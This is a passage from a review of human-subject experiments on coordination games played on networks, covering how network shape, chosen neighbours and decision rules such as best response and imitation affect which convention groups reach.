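The simulated agents described so far follow rules that researchers chose. Experiments with people can show whether real groups get stuck in disagreement, and whether players copy successful neighbours or respond to what their neighbours do. In most of these experiments, each player sits at a computer, picks one of two actions every round and plays it against the same anonymous neighbours. At the end, the researchers pay players for the points they earned.

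### Rings and grids

Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser (2000), in *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, compared four arrangements, with eight populations in each. Some students played in groups of three, where everyone played everyone. Others were placed on rings of 8 with two neighbours each, on rings of 16 with four neighbours each, or on 4 by 4 grids with opposite edges joined, also with four neighbours each. All played for 20 rounds.

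Two players earned 90 each if both chose A and 80 each if both chose B. If they chose differently, the A-player earned 10 and the B-player 60. Each player's payoff was the average over their neighbours. A is therefore the best response only if more than 70% of a player's neighbours choose it, which makes B risk-dominant. In the standard form, S = −7 and T = −2.

| Arrangement | Share of A, first round | Share of A, all rounds | Populations that ever reached all-A | Populations that ever reached all-B |
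|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of three | 75% | 88% | 8 | 1 |
| Ring, two neighbours | 69% | 72% | 5 | 2 |
| Ring, four neighbours | 53% | 66% | 4 | 1 |
| Grid, four neighbours | 49% | 39% | 1 | 5 |

The grid has equilibria in which players use both actions, for example with two adjacent rows on A and the other two on B. No population reached one, but those with four neighbours per player fully agreed in only about a quarter of the rounds. In the other rounds, players disagreed and kept changing their choices, so the disagreement lasted without freezing.

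Four of the eight rings of 16 reached all-A, and only one ever reached all-B. In Ellison's model, by contrast, best response and a few mistakes soon spread the risk-dominant convention.

Players on the larger ring and on the grid had identical instructions and did not know the shape of their network, yet they chose A much less often on the grid. Berninghaus and colleagues attribute this to how often players saw their neighbours change actions. On the ring, some of a player's neighbours are linked to each other, which makes the actions the player sees more stable, while on the grid none of them are. When simulated players followed the same response probabilities on both networks, they changed their action in 27% of decisions on the ring and 50% on the grid. The human players were more likely to choose the safe action if they had seen many changes.

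In another version, a player earned the lowest of the payoffs from its neighbours instead of the average, so an A-player with even one neighbour on B got only the payoff for a mismatch. This rule reduced the share of A on rings of 8 from 72% to 25%, but hardly changed it in groups of three.

### Cliques, hubs and random networks

None of these networks has the tight communities with few outside links that kept two conventions alive in the simulations of real social networks. In *Coordination on Networks*, Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013) built a 20-person network with such communities. It consists of four cliques of five, and each member has four neighbours inside the clique and one outside. They compared it with a random network in which everyone also has five neighbours. Each of four groups of 20 people played 30 rounds on two networks of each kind.

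Players earned 5 for matching on A and 3 for matching on B. In a mismatch, the A-player earned 1 and the B-player earned 4. These payoffs give S = −1 and T = 0.5, so A is the best response only if at least four of a player's five neighbours choose it. If two members of a clique play B, then B is the best response for the other three, whatever their outside neighbours do.

In the first round, about 85% of players chose A. If the players who chose B were scattered at random, about half the networks of cliques would have started with two or more of them in the same clique. Most of these networks therefore stayed divided in simulations where players chose best responses.

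People did so less often. Two of the eight networks ended split, which Antonioni and colleagues define as at least one clique having four or more A-players over the last five rounds and another having four or more B-players. In four networks all the cliques settled on A, and in the other two some cliques had not settled. Real groups can thus get stuck as the simulations suggest, but how often they do is very uncertain, because two out of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 3% and 65%.

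The simulations also predicted about 31% fewer A-players on the random network than on the cliques, but among human players the share of A did not differ significantly between the two.

Other experiments give only weak evidence that the shape of the network affects which convention people adopt. In *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, Cassar (2007) found that people tended towards the better convention on all three kinds of network, and significantly more often on small-world networks, which combine many triangles with a few long-distance links. Her populations of 18 people, with four neighbours each on average, played an equivalent game for about 80 rounds. But most runs ended with everyone choosing A, and Antonioni and colleagues consider the differences small and their significance doubtful. In *Equilibrium selection in network coordination games*,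 an experiment with groups of six, experienced groups coordinated on the better convention, and the network did not affect how likely inexperienced groups were to reach it.

The clearest case of lasting disagreement comes from a game in which people want different things. In *An experimental study of network effects on coordination in asymmetric games*, 240 people played in networks of 20, for 20 rounds on each network. Half earned 10 for matching on blue and 8 for matching on yellow, the other half earned the reverse, and nobody earned anything for a mismatch. One network was random, one was clustered and one had a few very well-connected people, but all three had the same number of links, about four per person.

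| Network | Settled by the last five rounds | Average p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered | 12 of 12 | 0.183 |
| Random | 6 of 12 | 0.116 |
| Centralised | 12 of 12 | 0.024 |

If p is the share of people choosing blue, p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even split and 0 for full agreement. Groups on the clustered networks usually settled with both colours in use. The paper describes the typical outcome as about half and half, although the average p(1 − p) of 0.183 is about what a split of 15 to 5 would give. On the centralised network, nearly everyone ended up with the same colour, and a simulation that started with the same preferences in the same positions correctly predicted that colour in 10 of 12 cases.

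Most of the random networks that settled reached agreement, but the difference between random and clustered networks was not statistically significant. The preferences also make a split easier to sustain than in the pure game, because a person who prefers blue does best by choosing it once 45% of their neighbours do.

### When people know that the group disagrees

People inside a uniform block may have a reason to change if they know that others elsewhere disagree.

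In *Local Signals, Global Stakes*, Brocas and Carrillo (2025) put players in networks of 10, 15 or 20. Everyone in a network won 50 cents if at any moment all of them had chosen the correct one of two colours, and nothing otherwise. At the start of each round, 60% of players received a hint with the correct colour and 40% a hint with the wrong one. They then had 60 to 90 seconds to change their choice as often as they liked, and their neighbours saw every change immediately. A round stopped as soon as the group succeeded, so while the clock was running, players knew that somebody still had the wrong colour.

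Undergraduates succeeded in 82% of rounds in networks of 10 players and 70% in networks of 15, compared with 26% and 21% for high school students. Only undergraduates played in networks of 20. They succeeded in 45% of rounds when they had more neighbours and the wrong hints were spread evenly, but in 5% when they had fewer neighbours and the wrong hints were concentrated in a few places.

Failed rounds ended with about half the players on each colour, like the frozen runs of imitators on sparse random networks. But in most conditions, the share of correct choices in a failed round ranged from about 30% to 70%, so these groups were still changing colours when time ran out.

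Some groups abandoned full agreement. In 32% of rounds, undergraduates in networks of 10 all chose the wrong colour at some point and then moved away from it. They stayed with it in only 1% of rounds. An agent using the voter rule, imitation or best response would leave full agreement only by mistake.

The networks of 15 consisted of three clusters of five, which could block agreement if members looked only at one another. When undergraduates switched away from a colour that their whole cluster shared, 51% of the time they saw no neighbour with the other colour. Among high school students this figure was 69%, although they changed their choices less often overall. Brocas and Carrillo suggest that undergraduates were more willing to suspect that their own cluster was wrong.

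### Small groups and short games

The critical degree for imitation, 9 links per agent in a population of 1,000, comes from simulations of the pure coordination game. None of these experiments uses that game, since each has a convention that pays more, participants who prefer different conventions, or a correct answer.

The populations are also too small to show whether 1,000 people with four or five neighbours each would reach agreement. With four links each and a random start, the expected number of protected groups of A-players is 0.6 among 20 agents and 31 among 1,000. Even 20 perfect imitators would therefore often lack protected groups for one or both actions, so they could reach agreement even if 1,000 would not.

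The uneven starts make such protection even rarer. In the experiment by Antonioni and colleagues, where 85% of players started on A and each player had five neighbours, the expected number of players who started on B with only B-playing neighbours is about 0.0002.

Brocas and Carrillo varied the population size and found that undergraduates did worse in larger networks. But their game requires unanimity, so each additional player is another person who can spoil the result. The decline may therefore have nothing to do with the number of links required for agreement.

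These experiments are also limited by their length. After 20 rounds, half of the random networks in the experiment with opposing preferences had not settled. Berninghaus and colleagues likewise consider 20 rounds too few for most of their populations with four neighbours per player. A short experiment can show that people still disagree at the end, but often cannot show whether the group is stuck or still changing slowly.

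### Choosing one's neighbours

In the rewiring model, agents could drop neighbours who played a different action. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2021), in *Free neighborhood choice boosts socially optimal outcomes in stag-hunt coordination problem*, tested how people behave when they can refuse to play with someone. They had 108 students play for 30 rounds in groups of six. In nine groups, everyone had to play everyone else. In the other nine, each player chose an action and proposed partners every round, and two players played each other only if each had proposed the other.

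Two players earned 95 each if both chose A and 75 each if both chose B. If they chose differently, the A-player earned 5 and the B-player 90. This gives S = −3.5 and T = 0.75, so A is the best response in a group of six only if all five others choose it. Two players who did not meet earned nothing from each other, less than any outcome of playing.

| Outcome for a pair, all rounds | Fixed neighbours | Chosen neighbours |
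|---|---|---|
| Both on A | 33% | 72% |
| Both on B | 54% | 12% |
| Different actions | 13% | 9% |
| No game | – | 7% |

In the first round, the share of pairs on A did not differ significantly between groups with fixed neighbours and groups whose players could choose their neighbours. The difference grew because groups that began with mixed choices moved towards B when neighbours were fixed and towards A when players could choose them.

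Riedl and colleagues measured the welfare gain on a scale where 0 is what everyone earns on B and 1 is what everyone earns on A. In the last ten rounds, the gain was 0.62 with chosen neighbours and 0.24 with fixed ones, about 2.5 times as large. The difference looks smaller in points, since players earned about 87 per possible game with chosen neighbours and 80 with fixed ones. In the first ten rounds, the gain was lower with chosen neighbours (−0.14) than with fixed ones (0.01), because refusing to play reduces both players' earnings.

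Refusal works by removing the A-players' incentive to switch and lowering the B-player's payoff. Suppose five players choose A and one chooses B. Each A-player earns 4 × 95 + 5 = 385 but would earn 4 × 90 + 75 = 435 by switching to B. If the A-players all refuse to play with the B-player, each earns 380, which is 5 points less, but would earn only 360 by switching, so A is again the best response. The B-player's payoff falls from 450 to 0.

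Players seldom dropped a partner. When a partner had just chosen B, A-players dropped them in 23% of cases, and they almost never dropped a partner who had chosen A. Of the B-players who were dropped, 51% played A in the next round, compared with 16% of those who were not. A-players usually took the dropped players back, so the groups did not split as the simulated networks did. In the last ten rounds, players had an average of 4.9 of the five possible partners.

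The groups with fixed neighbours show that people can hold on to A when best response would give it up. About 54% of these players chose A in the first round. If everyone had then best-responded simultaneously each round, only groups where all six started with A, about one group in 40, would have reached all-A. Yet the share of pairs on A stayed near one third throughout. Because these groups are complete graphs, they do not show whether choosing partners would free people from disagreement on a sparse network.

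### Best response, imitation and habit

Players can copy a successful neighbour only if they know what the neighbours earn, and many designs hide this.

| Experiment | People per network | Neighbours each | Rounds | Information about others' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berninghaus and colleagues | 3 to 16 | 2 or 4 | 20 | None |
| Antonioni and colleagues | 20 | 5 | 30 per network | None |
| *An experimental study of network effects on coordination in asymmetric games* | 20 | About 4 on average | 20 per network | None |
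| Riedl and colleagues | 6 | Up to 5 | 30 | Everyone's choices, from which earnings follow |

In the first three experiments, players saw how many neighbours had chosen each action and what they themselves had earned, but not what their neighbours had earned. They therefore could not use unconditional imitation or the replicator rule, so these experiments are not evidence that people would avoid either rule if they could use it.

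In the fixed groups of Riedl and colleagues, players could have worked out who earned most, but the two rules almost always lead to the same choice. If at least two players choose B, both rules lead everyone to B. The rules differ only when a single player chooses B, because that player earns more than the others but would earn even more by joining them.

Two other experiments report how many choices agree with best response. *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games* (Mäs and Nax, 2016) reports 96% for people on networks. In *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics* (Lim and Neary, 2016), 20 people played with all the others for 200 rounds, and more than 92% of choices were best responses to the previous round. There seems to be no comparable figure for imitation, and no breakdown of choices into imitation, best response and random error.

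The high percentages are weaker evidence of which rule people follow than they appear, because once everyone plays A, a best responder, an imitator, someone who copies at random and someone who never changes all keep playing A. We can distinguish these rules only by looking at decisions where they predict different choices.

Lim and Neary's game creates such decisions. In one version, 11 players earn 0.57 for matching on the first action and 0.43 for matching on the second, while the other nine earn 0.33 and 0.67. If each group plays the action it prefers, the 11 earn an average of 0.30 per partner and the nine earn 0.28. An imitator among the nine would copy the better-paid players, although its payoff would fall to 0.19, whereas a best responder would stay. People started close to this state on average, so a best-response share above 92% counts against imitation here. Mäs and Nax could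 not make this comparison because their players did not know what others earned.

In the laboratory study by Berninghaus and colleagues, players departed from best response mainly when their neighbours were evenly divided. The table shows how often players with four neighbours chose A.

| Neighbours on A in the previous round | Ring | Grid | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 95% | 100% |
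| 3 | 91% | 79% | 100% |
| 2 | 47% | 42% | 0% |
| 1 | 12% | 20% | 0% |
| 0 | 3% | 2% | 0% |

When two neighbours chose A and two chose B, B would have earned a player 70 and A 50, but players still chose A more than 40% of the time. In the second half of the game, this fell to 40% on the ring and 36% on the grid. Players came closer to following the local majority than to maximising their next payoff, which helps to explain how half the larger rings reached the better convention.

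Players also tended strongly to repeat their previous choice. On the ring, players with evenly divided neighbours chose A 67% of the time if they had chosen it in the previous round, and 24% if they had not. Antonioni and colleagues found the same tendency and rejected pure best response. Under that rule, the probability of choosing A would jump from 0 to 1 when a fourth neighbour out of five adopts it. In their estimates, it rises gradually before that point and then jumps by less than 10 percentage points. Their fitted equation implies that a player with three of five neighbours on A chooses A about 86% of the time after choosing it in the previous round, and about 32% after choosing B. When they gave simulated agents the observed response pattern instead of best response, the predicted difference between cliques and random networks disappeared, as it had in the laboratory.

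Some evidence supports imitation as well. Antonioni and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which some groups of eight played on a ring and in others everyone played with everyone else. Best response described the fully connected groups well on average, but a form of imitation fitted the players on the ring better. The ring is where the two rules can lead to different conventions, so it would be worth testing this finding in an experiment that shows players their neighbours' payoffs.

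The remaining choices are not the random errors that most theories of rare mistakes assume. Mäs and Nax found that people depart from best response less often when they would lose more by doing so, as the logit rule predicts. Lim and Neary found that departures depend on what the best response would earn but not on what the departure would earn, contrary to that rule. They note that half of the treatments in Mäs and Nax's experiment had only six payoff levels, compared with 80 in each of their own, which made it a weaker test of how potential losses affect departures.

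In surveys after the experiment, players told Lim and Neary that they had sometimes deliberately departed from the current convention to signal that they were unhappy with it. In the groups of six, people's reactions to such departures also cast doubt on the idea that noise favours the risk-dominant convention. Deliberate departures support Bergin and Lipman's objection to treating all mistakes as equally likely.
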